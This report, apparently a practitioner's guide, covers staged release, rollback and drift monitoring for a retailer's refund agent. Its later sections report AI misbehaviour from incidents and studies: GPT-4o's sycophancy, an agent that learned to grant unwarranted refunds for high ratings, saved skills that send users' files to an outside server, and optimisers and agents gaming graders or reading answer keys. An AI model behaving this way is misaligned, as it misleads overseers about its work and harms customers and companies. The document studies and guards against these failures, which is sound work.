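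A canary shows how customers react to the candidate's replies, which a shadow run cannot do. It also limits the damage from a faulty update. If the update wrongly refused every customer with an older order, a 5% canary would turn away about ten people a day instead of 200.

Five per cent of the refund agent's traffic is 1,000 conversations a day, which is enough to catch a broad fault quickly. If the candidate handled 87% of conversations correctly and the incumbent 90%, a day's traffic would be enough to detect the difference almost nine times in ten, provided someone scored every conversation correctly.

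Rare faults are much harder to catch. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 2,000, the chance that it won't appear in 1,000 conversations is (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or 61%.

| Share of traffic | Conversations a day | Average number of faults a day | Chance of a day with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 25% | 5,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 50% | 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 20,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

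The retailer would have to stay at 5% for six days to bring the chance of missing this fault down to 5%.

An update that shows no faults in an early stage may still have some. After n conversations without a fault, the true fault rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. If an update handles 5% of traffic for three days and completes 3,000 conversations without a fault, its fault rate could still be about one in 1,000, or 20 faults a day at full traffic.

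These figures also assume that the retailer notices every fault. If its monitoring catches only half of them, the chance of a day without an alarm rises from 61% to 78%. The retailer might tolerate one clumsy reply in 2,000 conversations, but it should use a coded check to prevent something like an unlimited refund, because a canary could easily miss it.

### Keeping a conversation on one version

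Foundry ties each session, the working space behind a chat, to one version of the agent when the session begins, according to Microsoft's *Manage hosted agent sessions*. This prevents a customer from being told "30 days" in one message and "14 days" in the next, which would be good reason to complain even if each version followed its own instructions.

Sessions can last up to 30 days, so an old version can keep serving some customers for weeks after a switch. Rolling back by changing the traffic rules sends new sessions to the earlier version, but sessions that began on the faulty version would stay there until the retailer ended them.

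If the software picks a version at random for each conversation, a customer who writes three times during a 5% canary release has a 14% chance of getting both versions. Vectara, which sells an agent platform, recommends splitting traffic by account so that each customer stays with one version for the whole trial.

Some products can change an agent in the middle of a conversation. Help Net Security's *LaunchDarkly adds real-time controls for AI agents in production* (2026) reports that LaunchDarkly, a software company, claims its configuration changes reach live agents in under 200 milliseconds, before a customer sees a bad reply. Such a fast change would be useful if the agent had started paying refunds to the wrong people. For an ordinary update, the retailer should let open conversations finish on the version they started with, unless a rule changes in the meantime.

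### Deciding in advance when to stop

A new prompt can completely change an agent's answers without changing response times or error rates, according to Microsoft's training module, so ordinary server monitoring is little help in catching a bad update. The module recommends comparing the new version's quality scores with those of the current version at each stage, and rolling back automatically if the new version scores too far below it.

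However, its sample program does this badly. Every four hours, it scores the canary on a fixed set of test questions and adds 20 percentage points of traffic if the score is within 5% of the baseline. A candidate that kept passing would go from 5% to full traffic in about 20 hours, although the module's text recommends spending the first 24 hours at 5%. The program also does not measure what happens to the customers the canary is serving, because it relies on the fixed test questions.

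A stopping threshold also has to allow for chance variation in scores. Snowflake's *Evaluate and Gate a Lending Agent with Cortex Agent Evaluations*, a supplier's guide that uses invented loan data, compared repeated runs of the same unchanged agent. Average scores moved by up to 0.03, and the agent called different tools on 11 of the 40 questions. A rule that stopped a release whenever the average score fell by 0.02 would sometimes stop it because of chance alone.

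Complaints are a noisy signal too. Suppose 2% of the refund agent's conversations normally lead to a complaint, or about 20 a day in the canary. If the retailer stops the release when complaints reach 30 in a day, it will raise a false alarm on about one day in 50. But if the update pushes the complaint rate up to 3%, the alarm will go off on only about half the days.

Complaints are also one-sided, since few people complain about a refund they weren't owed. The retailer needs a program to find wrong refunds by working out each return window from the order record and comparing it with what the agent did. The retailer could stop the release after a single refund above the permitted maximum, or when ordinary date errors become clearly more frequent than under the incumbent version.

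### A length limit at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic released a prompt change that had passed its tests and withdrew it four days later. The company gives its account in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy, so staff added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more.

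Anthropic found no regressions in several weeks of internal testing and released the prompt line with the new model on 16 April. Users had already been complaining about Claude Code for other reasons. While investigating those complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

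Running the original tests for more weeks would probably not have revealed the problem, because none of them measured what the line had damaged. The release date probably also made the cause harder to identify, since anyone who noticed a change on 16 April could have attributed it to the new model.

Two earlier changes made the complaints harder to interpret. On 4 March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, but it reversed this on 7 April after users objected. On 26 March, it had released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful. Anthropic did not catch the bug in human or automated code review, several kinds of test, or use by its own staff, and fixed it on 10 April.

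Each change affected different users at different times, and at first Anthropic could not tell the complaints from normal variation. Releasing one change at a time would let the retailer identify which change caused a problem and which one to withdraw. Its canary should also include customers who return to a conversation after a long break.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep checking the effect of individual lines. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the agent less capable. It is uncertain whether a gradual release would have caught the length limit, because the drop appeared on only one test and most users' programming requests have no set answer to check the results against.

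### Flattery at OpenAI

A year earlier, OpenAI had released an update that did well with a small group of users, but it then had to withdraw the update from everyone. The update was a retrained version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It changed the model's weights instead of its configuration, but the release steps were much the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

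| Check before release | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good | No release test measured sycophancy |
| A/B test, which gives two versions to different users and compares the results | The small group with the new version seemed to like it | Users can like a model that flatters them |
| Expert testers | Some said the behaviour felt slightly off | They had not been asked to look for sycophancy |

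OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, despite a few experts' unease, and now calls that the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of rating as a measure, so a model trained to win users' approval should do well on them.

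The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers before some releases.

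Customer satisfaction could mislead the retailer in the same way, because an agent that refunds everyone will please customers. If the returns manager reads the canary's conversations and suspects a problem, delaying the rollout by a few days will usually do less harm than discovering the problem once the update handles all traffic.

Unlike the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt, both changes went through the companies' normal release process. People made both, so neither incident shows whether updates drafted by a model fail more often.

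### What a rollback leaves behind

Noticing a fault quickly matters more than rolling back quickly. The retailer handles about 14 conversations a minute, so the faulty version would handle about 70 more during a rollback that takes five minutes, AWS's target. If staff take two days to notice a fault at full traffic, that version will have handled 40,000 conversations before the rollback starts.

A rollback has to restore the whole configuration at once. The March update makes the order date a required input to the refund tool. If an engineer restored the old returns skill but left the new tool in place, the agent might not supply the date, and the tool could reject every refund.

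Even a complete rollback changes only what the agent does next.

| What remains | What the retailer has to do |
|---|---|
| Refunds paid by mistake | Decide whether to reclaim the money or write it off |
| Customers wrongly refused | Find them and offer the refund, since many won't ask twice |
| Promises the agent made | Correct them before customers rely on them, or honour them |
| Notes the faulty version saved to memory | Remove them, or the restored version may treat them as precedents |
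| Conversations still open on the faulty version | End them or pass them to staff |

All of this depends on a record of which version handled each conversation. Without one, the retailer would have to check every refund and refusal from the period.

Holding payments lets the retailer undo more of the damage from a bad update. If a fifth of conversations end in a proposed refund, a 5% canary produces about 200 proposed refunds a day. The retailer could hold these for 24 hours and cancel the wrong ones if it stops the release. Customers in the canary would wait a day longer for their money, and the agent would have to tell them about the delay.

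### Microsoft Foundry's update loop

Microsoft now sells tools that connect many of these steps. Microsoft (2026) published a description of the full loop on 6 November:

1. A schedule or an alert starts the process, which reads recent quality scores, error records and the list of newly approved models.
2. Triage checks whether the agent's configuration is really at fault. Scores can also fall because a tool has failed, customers have started asking for something new, or someone has changed the grader.
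3. Foundry samples recent conversations, leaving out repetitive messages and redacting private content by default. People then review the label that gives the right outcome for each case.
4. The Agent Optimizer searches for better instructions, skills, tool descriptions and models, using separate training and validation cases.
5. The customer's release software applies the chosen candidate and opens a pull request for an engineer to review.
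6. The candidate then has to pass a held-out set of regression tests. If it is promoted, it becomes the baseline for the next round.

The triage step is valuable because a new prompt can't repair a broken order database, and using an optimiser on that problem might add instructions that do harm once the database is working again.

In step 4, one model reads the failed runs and suggests what to change. Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* reports that using a stronger model in this role improved results more than any other single change, although it gives no figures. Microsoft requires a developer's review because some fixes had passed the tests and then caused regressions on inputs the tests did not cover. When Microsoft wrote this, releasing a candidate replaced the live version outright, and a way to split traffic between the two was still in development.

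The optimizer's ranking also needs careful review, because it recommends the candidate with the highest average score even if that candidate fails more checks. In the sample results in Microsoft's documentation, the recommended candidate raises the average score from 0.76 to 0.80 but lowers the share of checks passed from 83% to 80%. Microsoft's scale treats a 0.04 gain in score as worth deploying, but for a refund agent, the extra failures could matter more than the better average.

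Microsoft leaves the customer to provide a safe environment for running the tools, the reviewed labels, the script that decides whether a candidate may be released, and the canary routing. So the retailer would still have to define a correct refund and decide how many errors it will accept and which of its customers get the new version first. As with AWS's service, someone would also have to supply any rule not yet in effect.

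These descriptions come from the vendor, Microsoft, which does not report how many faults the loop has caught or missed. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reported in November that the optimizer was still in preview, and Microsoft advises against using preview features in production.

### Decagon's versioning

Decagon sells customer-service agents, and its product focuses on releasing updates. *Introducing Agent Versioning* (Jiang, 2025) describes how staff edit procedures, tools and style guidelines in separate workspaces that do not affect the live agent. The system records each edit in Git, a version-control program, so staff can see what changed, restore an earlier version and look up which version handled a conversation.

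| Step | Microsoft Foundry | Decagon |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A model proposes edits from failed runs | Staff write the edits |
| Testing | Held-out cases, with pass rules from the customer | Unit tests or simulated conversations |
| Approval | An engineer reviews a pull request | The customer decides whether to require it |
| Live comparison | The customer builds the canary routing | Built-in charts compare versions that share traffic |

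Comparing the old and new versions over the same period is sensible, because a new version released after Christmas would otherwise handle a different mix of returns than the old one did. The monitoring company Datadog has added a similar comparison on live traffic, according to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026).

The measures Jiang lists are customer satisfaction, conversation volume and deflection (the share of requests that never reach human staff). None shows whether a refund was correct. An agent that paid every claim would probably do well on satisfaction and deflection, so the retailer would also have to check refunds against the order dates.

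Jiang also suggests testing two ways of handling partial refunds, one that offers credit immediately and one that requires approval. This tests the business policy as well as the agent, and customers with the same problem are treated differently during the test. A company may be free to do this when the credit is optional, but it can't when the law sets the rule.

### A rule with a fixed start date

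Suppose a new law entitles customers who return faulty goods to a refund of the delivery charge from 1 July, and a retailer gets 400 such requests a day. If the retailer starts a gradual release that day, with the new version handling 5%, 25% and 50% of requests on the first three days, the old version will wrongly refuse 380, 300 and 200 customers. In total, 880 customers will not get the refund, while 320 with the same claim will.

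Starting three days early would avoid this, but the retailer would pay 320 customers a charge it did not yet owe. Starting early works only because the new rule is more generous. If the new rule were stricter, starting early would deny customers something they were still entitled to.

The alternative is to rehearse the update in shadow and then switch everyone at once.

| | Shadow run, then full switch | Gradual release |
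|---|---|---|
| Customers with identical claims | Get the same rule from the first day | Get different rules until the release ends |
| Evidence before everyone is exposed | Decisions on copied requests | Real payments and customers' reactions |
| First-day harm from a fault in 1% of conversations | 200 customers | 10 customers at a 5% share |

Microsoft's training module recommends a full switch for configuration changes and urgent fixes, and a canary release for checking behaviour, but both recommendations apply to a new business rule.

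The retailer can often avoid the choice by releasing the new version before the rule starts. Its March draft contains both return windows and applies one based on the order date. Until 1 March, the old window applies to every order, so the draft and the incumbent should make the same decisions. A canary in February would treat nobody unfairly, and the new window would start for everyone on the same day without another release. The delivery-charge rule could work the same way, with a condition on the request date.

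A February canary never uses the 14-day window, however, so the retailer has to test that window in shadow with the dates moved forward, as in its copied test cases. Adding 60 days to every date the candidate sees is enough to move any order that is up to 30 days old past 1 March.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3–9 February | Shadow run on all conversations, with real dates and with dates moved forward |
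| 10–15 February | Canary at 5%, with refunds held for a day |
| 16–19 February | 25% for two days, then 50% for two days |
| 20 February | Full release |
| 28 February | End any conversations still on the old version |
| 1 March | The 14-day window starts for new orders |
| 16 March | The first late requests on new orders arrive, so staff watch refunds closely again |

Without the step on 28 February, a session that began on 19 February on a platform like Foundry could last until 21 March and promise 30 days to customers with new orders.

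After 1 March, the retailer can no longer go back to the old version, because that would restore the old rule. It needs a reserve version that contains the two return windows and as few other changes as possible, and it should test that version alongside the main one. The only other fallback is to send refund requests to staff, who could receive 4,000 a day at full traffic.

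## How does an agent's behaviour drift, and what holds it in place?

Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour that nobody decided on. It is usually gradual but can be sudden. Suppose the retailer releases no updates after 1 March and nobody edits a prompt or a skill. By June, its refund agent pays refunds in 22% of conversations instead of 20%, or 400 more refunds a day.

The agent may have saved notes or skills that affect its later decisions. The company or its supplier may have replaced the model but kept the same prompt, expecting the agent to behave as before. Or customers may have started asking for different things, which changes the overall results even if the agent handles each kind of request as it always did.

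### Telling the sources apart

Error-rate alarms miss drift just as they miss a bad prompt, so *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends monitoring the agent's outputs. The retailer could track the share of conversations that end in a refund. But *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) notes that a shift in outputs does not prove that performance is worse, so the extra 400 refunds might all be correct.

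The retailer can narrow down the cause by rerunning stored cases. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure, the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_t+1(x)]

Here x is a request, and g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses, such as refund, refuse or hand over to staff. In practice, the team estimates D as the share of stored cases whose outcome changes. These cases need inspection, but the measure misses changes within an outcome. For example, if the agent still refuses a late return but now quotes the wrong return deadline, D does not change.

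The same comparison works for one agent on two dates. Running the cases once with the memory and skills saved on release day, and once with today's, separates the three sources.

| Source of drift | Typical sign in live traffic | Stored cases with release-day memory and skills | Stored cases with today's memory and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own notes and skills | Decisions change between releases, sometimes after a single conversation | Same results | Different results |
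| A replaced model | Many kinds of case change on one date | Different results | Different results |
| Different requests | The mix of products, reasons or languages changes | Same results | Same results |

A broken tool or an altered grader can produce similar signs, so Microsoft Foundry's triage checks for both before anyone edits the prompt.

Some outcomes will also change by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites measurements from 2023 in which the same model version gave different answers on repeated runs 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. At those rates, 500 stored cases would show 14 to 35 changed outcomes without any drift. The retailer should therefore rerun the unchanged agent a few times to measure how often its outcomes normally vary.

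Someone still has to check whether the changed decisions are wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combined a small number of human labels with labels from a model, which shortened the time to an alarm in a test where the questions suddenly became harder. A program can check the return windows, so the retailer can save its human labels for questions such as whether a jacket is "unused".

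### A new model under the old prompt

A company can't keep the same commercial model forever, because providers retire models roughly every 12 months, according to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026). *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications responded to such retirements. Only 8% of the code changes modified a prompt, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or regression suite in their description. Some developers may have run tests without mentioning them, and companies may be more careful, but many projects seem to change little more than the model's name.

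In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated half the requirements for its task. When the researchers kept the prompts fixed but switched between versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3, performance on a requirement fell in 22.9% of cases.

Compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt left unstated, nearly twice the share for stated requirements. After one GPT-4o update, the model was 14% less likely to mention customer support information. The models date from 2024, but newer ones also have default behaviours that a company can come to rely on. If the refund agent has always told customers how to appeal a refused refund without being instructed to, a new model could stop doing so, and no diff would show the change.

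Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether an agent's written rules and memories hold its behaviour steady when the model changes. They gave three open models from different families the same persona, which called rules non-negotiable, and the same three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. Each run had three steps:

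1. The researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure.
2. They gave it a workplace case with several options, some of which broke the rules.
3. They challenged its choice and asked again.

In 5,760 runs across 12 regulated fields, some model replacements changed the agent's decisions significantly and others did not. Every model had generated a claim of full compliance in the first step. The persona and memories made one model much more compliant but had a negligible effect on the other two. A new model's statement that it will follow the refund policy therefore doesn't show that it will, and neither does an earlier replacement that went well. Replacing a model with its direct successor may be less disruptive than switching between model families, as this experiment did.

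Notes written by the old model can also cause trouble for the new one. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and Ray in which memories stored in fixed fields transferred reliably. With compressed notes in ordinary language, accuracy rose or fell by 9 to 13 points, depending on which model replaced which. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) advises companies to test the new model on the old memory store and to keep the source history so that they can rebuild the notes.

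A provider can even change the model behind an unchanged name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 under the same model name two months apart and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Pinning the agent's configuration does not prevent this if it names a model that the provider can update. Where the provider offers a dated version of the model, the retailer should use it.

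Graders are models too, so they have the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared models' ratings of search results with human ratings. With one fixed prompt, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6%. With a more structured prompt, the same replacement raised it from 39.0% to 45.1%.

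For the first prompt, Yu and colleagues report that the newer model got wrong 28% of the ratings the older one got right. The agreement figures imply that the 28% is a share of all ratings, in which case the newer model got wrong nearly half of the ratings the older one got right. If the retailer upgraded its grader like this, its agent's score could fall even though the agent had not changed. The retailer should avoid changing the agent's model and the grader's model at the same time, and should have the old and new graders score the same conversations before it switches.

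### Customers who ask for different things

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used requests that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They fine-tuned small models on requests from one period, user group or region, then tested them on requests from another. They compared each model head-to-head with one trained on requests from the new setting. Across 192 settings, the models trained on a different setting lost an average of 73% of these comparisons.

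A model loses a comparison even if its answer is only slightly worse, so the 73% figure does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%. A large model without fine-tuning would probably cope better with unfamiliar requests. The measurements of the requests are more useful to the retailer. On a scale where 1 means two sets of requests are alike and 0 means they have little in common, sets from different periods averaged 0.54, while sets from different regions averaged 0.05. Opening in a new country could change what customers ask far more than a few months of ordinary trading.

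New requests can also make a test set misleading. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) studied a Microsoft agent that creates spreadsheets and other documents. For privacy reasons, staff can't read users' requests, so a model labels each request by features such as purpose, tone and length, and the team compares only the labels.

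The team's hand-written spreadsheet tests scored 0.284 for similarity to a week of traffic in April 2026, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. Requests that the researchers generated to match that traffic scored 0.917. A model grader gave the agent 4.29 out of 5 for accuracy on the hand-written tests but 3.71 on the generated requests.

This shows a mismatch at one moment, not a change over time. Staff had also written the old tests to cover the product's functions rather than to resemble traffic. A regression pool, which consists of past problems, could also differ from live traffic. The retailer can check each month whether its test cases have roughly the same mix of products, return reasons and languages as live conversations, while keeping extra cases for rare but costly errors.

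### Agents that change themselves

The largest changes in safety were measured in agents that learn without supervision. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied four parts of an agent that can evolve: the model's weights, the memory, the tools and the workflow (the order in which the agent combines its steps). For weights, memory and workflow, they ran existing safety tests before and after the agent improved itself on ordinary tasks. The table shows results for two coding agents on requests for harmful programs.

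| Part that evolved | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% |

All the models that trained themselves on their own data also became less safe. In another test, the researchers had agents build a tool in one task and reuse it in a riskier one. An average of 65.5% of cases ended unsafely across eight models, though there was no earlier figure to compare this with.

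The new workflow generated three answers and combined them into one. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most dangerous. A person reading the edit would have had little reason to object.

Shao and colleagues also tested agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They put a history of past actions and customer ratings into the prompt, then sent a new request. In more than 60% of the 40 cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had earned high ratings at the expense of the customer or the company, but none did so without the history.

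In a longer simulation, a service agent handled 100 rounds of conversation, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

The score is based on ten test requests, each worth ten points, so the exact size of the collapse means little. The logs are better evidence because they point to a particular conversation. A company that looked only at the first 50 rounds would have concluded that the memory was safe. Customers can also manipulate the feedback that an agent learns from.

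### Saved skills that prove unsafe later

A saved skill can spread a bad procedure further than a single note can. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (*Practice Makes Unsafe*, 2026) describe a developer who asks an agent for a script that sends local settings files, which often contain passwords, to a team server. The agent saves the script as the standard way to set up a project. Much later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent installs a script that sends that person's files to the same outside server.

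The researchers built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. The first 18 tasks in each sequence alternated between three malicious tasks and three harmless ones, and the last three were harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers wiped everything between tasks except the skills, so any harm in the last three tasks that did not occur without saved skills had to come from the skills. They tested four agents with five or six methods of writing skills, for 21 combinations in all. Every combination wrote unsafe skills, 19 loaded them in the new session, and 15 then caused harm.

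On average, 13.1% of the final tasks ended in harm, compared with 1.5% when Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones. In two combinations they examined more closely, harm rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% is much higher than the 1.5% average, so something else may cause part of the harm in those two. Even so, three malicious tasks were enough to cause most of the increase, and later harmless experience did not reverse it.

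Skills also made the agents more useful in 15 of the 21 combinations, so a company that judged its agent only by completed tasks could approve the method even though it was spreading the harm.

### What carries over to a company with approval gates

The percentages do not apply directly to a retailer's refund agent. In both studies, the agents saved what they had learned without a person's approval. In each of Mao and colleagues' sequences, nine of the 21 tasks were deliberately malicious, far more than a retailer should expect. Many of the tests also asked for harmful code, which a refund agent should not be able to run.

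An approval gate would stop some of these changes, but perhaps not the worst ones. When a model rated how legitimate the unsafe steps in saved skills would look to a reviewer, the average was around 4 out of 5 for most methods. The harmful workflow also looked harmless. Tests of the agent's behaviour would be more likely to catch both the unsafe steps and the workflow, if they included the right cases. ESCROW's four-round replay is closer to a gated business system, and its regression pool preserved most earlier repairs, but it measured accuracy on mortgage documents rather than safety.

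The refund case is the most relevant to the retailer because agents can often save memory notes without the approval that prompt edits need. A single such note changed the simulated agent's policy. A coded check would still block refunds outside the return window, but it would not stop the agent from becoming too generous where the policy allows discretion. The retailer can address this by treating any note that could affect a refund decision as a proposed update that needs approval.

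### A better score without better work

An automatic optimiser can also cause drift even when every update passes its test. It searches for edits that raise the score, but can't distinguish edits that improve the work from those that exploit a flaw in the grader. If the flaw is easier to exploit than the work is to improve, the search will tend to produce edits that exploit it. Testing on new cases doesn't help, because the same grader makes the same mistake on them.

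*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example. A model rated the quality of software projects from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote its instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. The optimiser replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The model then returned prose without any ratings, and the test program recorded each missing rating as a 3. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the empty instructions as the best version.

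In an invented example, the reference ratings for three projects are 2, 3 and 4. A grader that gives 3, 4 and 5 ranks the projects correctly but is off by 1 each time. A grader that gives every project a 3 is off by only 0.67 on average, even though its ratings don't distinguish between the projects.

Wahi describes other failures from the same work, mostly on contract and compliance reviews. Agents scored 100% by reading stored answer keys, although their true ability was 68%. In another case, a wrong label led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules. A grader that rewards polite, complete replies could cause a similar failure in the refund agent, since an optimiser could raise the score by making wrong refusals sound more considerate.

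### Comparing with a fixed reference

A fixed reference version limits compounding losses across updates and also exposes slow drift between updates. A loss of 0.2 points a week is too small to notice, but it adds up to about 10 points in a year.

Shao and colleagues' simulation suggests that this can work. Repeating the same kind of safety check every ten rounds revealed the collapse, though up to ten rounds after the harmful conversation. But a reference only detects drift, so someone still has to remove the bad note. A reference also wouldn't detect a change in customers' requests, because its stored cases stay the same.

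The retailer can't run its January version once the provider has withdrawn the model, so it should store the reference's decisions on every test case as well as the reference's files. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its model changes, until the team has validated it again and built a new reference. Staff would have to handle every refund request while the refund agent was suspended. The retailer could avoid most of this by testing the new model while the old one is still available, with a bridge test between the two.

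### Limits the drafting model cannot change

After these failures, Wahi separated the jobs. One model diagnoses errors, another drafts a small edit and a third reviews it, but none of them can apply the edit or access the files. A coordinating agent runs the tests and applies approved edits. An edit must also pass fixed program checks, which the reviewing model can't overrule. The system keeps an edit only if the pass rate on the training cases does not fall.

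Such a limit would have stopped the empty scoring guide if the program had counted missing ratings as failures. The system also includes trap cases that no agent can pass honestly, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. For example, the retailer could invent an order and put a random refund amount for it in the answer key. An agent that produces that amount has almost certainly seen the key.

Limits in program code constrain an agent more strongly than instructions do. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, the rate of harmful choices in the rating experiment fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, which is still far too high.

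However, locking an answer key also preserves its errors. The optimiser that deleted correct compliance rules did so to match a wrong label, and it would still have deleted them if it had been unable to edit the label. Wahi's account is one engineer's field report, with 9 to 100 cases per test suite, so it is better evidence of how these limits can work than of how often they succeed.

### Reviewing all the rules together

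Rules that were consistent when the company approved them can later conflict, even if nobody edits them. Suppose one of the retailer's skills says "replace items that arrive broken if the customer reports it within 30 days", and another says "no exchanges after the return window closes". In February, both limits were 30 days. On 1 March, the retailer shortened the return window. If a customer orders a jacket in March, it arrives broken and she reports it on day 20, she qualifies for a replacement under the first rule but not under the second. A reviewer who read only the lines that changed on 1 March would have seen neither rule.

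A periodic review would look for pairs of rules that apply to the same case and give different answers. The parcel carrier's refined set has 62 rules, which make 1,891 pairs. A model can screen the pairs and write a test case for each suspected conflict, and the returns manager can decide which rule takes precedence.

Better evidence supports keeping the set small. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy fell by as much as 19% as they put more requirements into one prompt, even though each was reasonable on its own. Optimisers that took the requirements into account raised accuracy by an average of 4.8%. One of these chose which requirements to state and cut the prompt's length by 43%.

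But their results on model updates suggest a risk in deleting too many rules. A rule may look unnecessary because the current model follows it anyway, but compliance with such unstated requirements was the most likely to drop when the model changed. If the retailer deletes a rule for this reason, it should keep the rule's test case. The experiments did not test regular reviews, so they don't show whether the retailer should hold one every month or every year.

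### Expiry dates for learned rules

Mao and colleagues' SafeEvolve system provides the closest test of expiry, though it retires skills based on evidence rather than by date. It checks each skill for unsafe steps when the agent writes it, then records how tasks turn out when the agent uses it. It withdraws any skill with too much recorded harm, too high a risk score or too low an estimated usefulness.

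| Version, tested on one agent with two skill-writing methods | Loaded an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve without retirement | 17.3% | 5.3% | 60.7% |
| Complete SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |

Retiring skills halved how often the agent loaded unsafe ones, but on these 150 tasks it prevented only about two cases of harm and left 30 more tasks unfinished. Most of the protection came from the other parts of the system. A less strict version, which tested repaired skills on harmless tasks and suspended doubtful ones before retiring them, completed 52.0% of tasks and caused harm in 5.3%.

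Expiry by date is a blunter method, because a rule's age doesn't show whether it works. It could remove a good rule for Christmas returns because nobody needed it in the summer. It would also have been too slow for the simulated service agent. A note that lasts 30 days can mislead the agent for 30 days, and each generous refund may earn another high rating and produce a new note.

The retailer could instead retest each learned rule when it reaches its date. The team would run the relevant cases with and without the rule, and renew the rule only if the agent does worse without it. Rules from the company's written policy should not expire this way unless the policy sets an end date, as the exception for orders placed before 1 March does.
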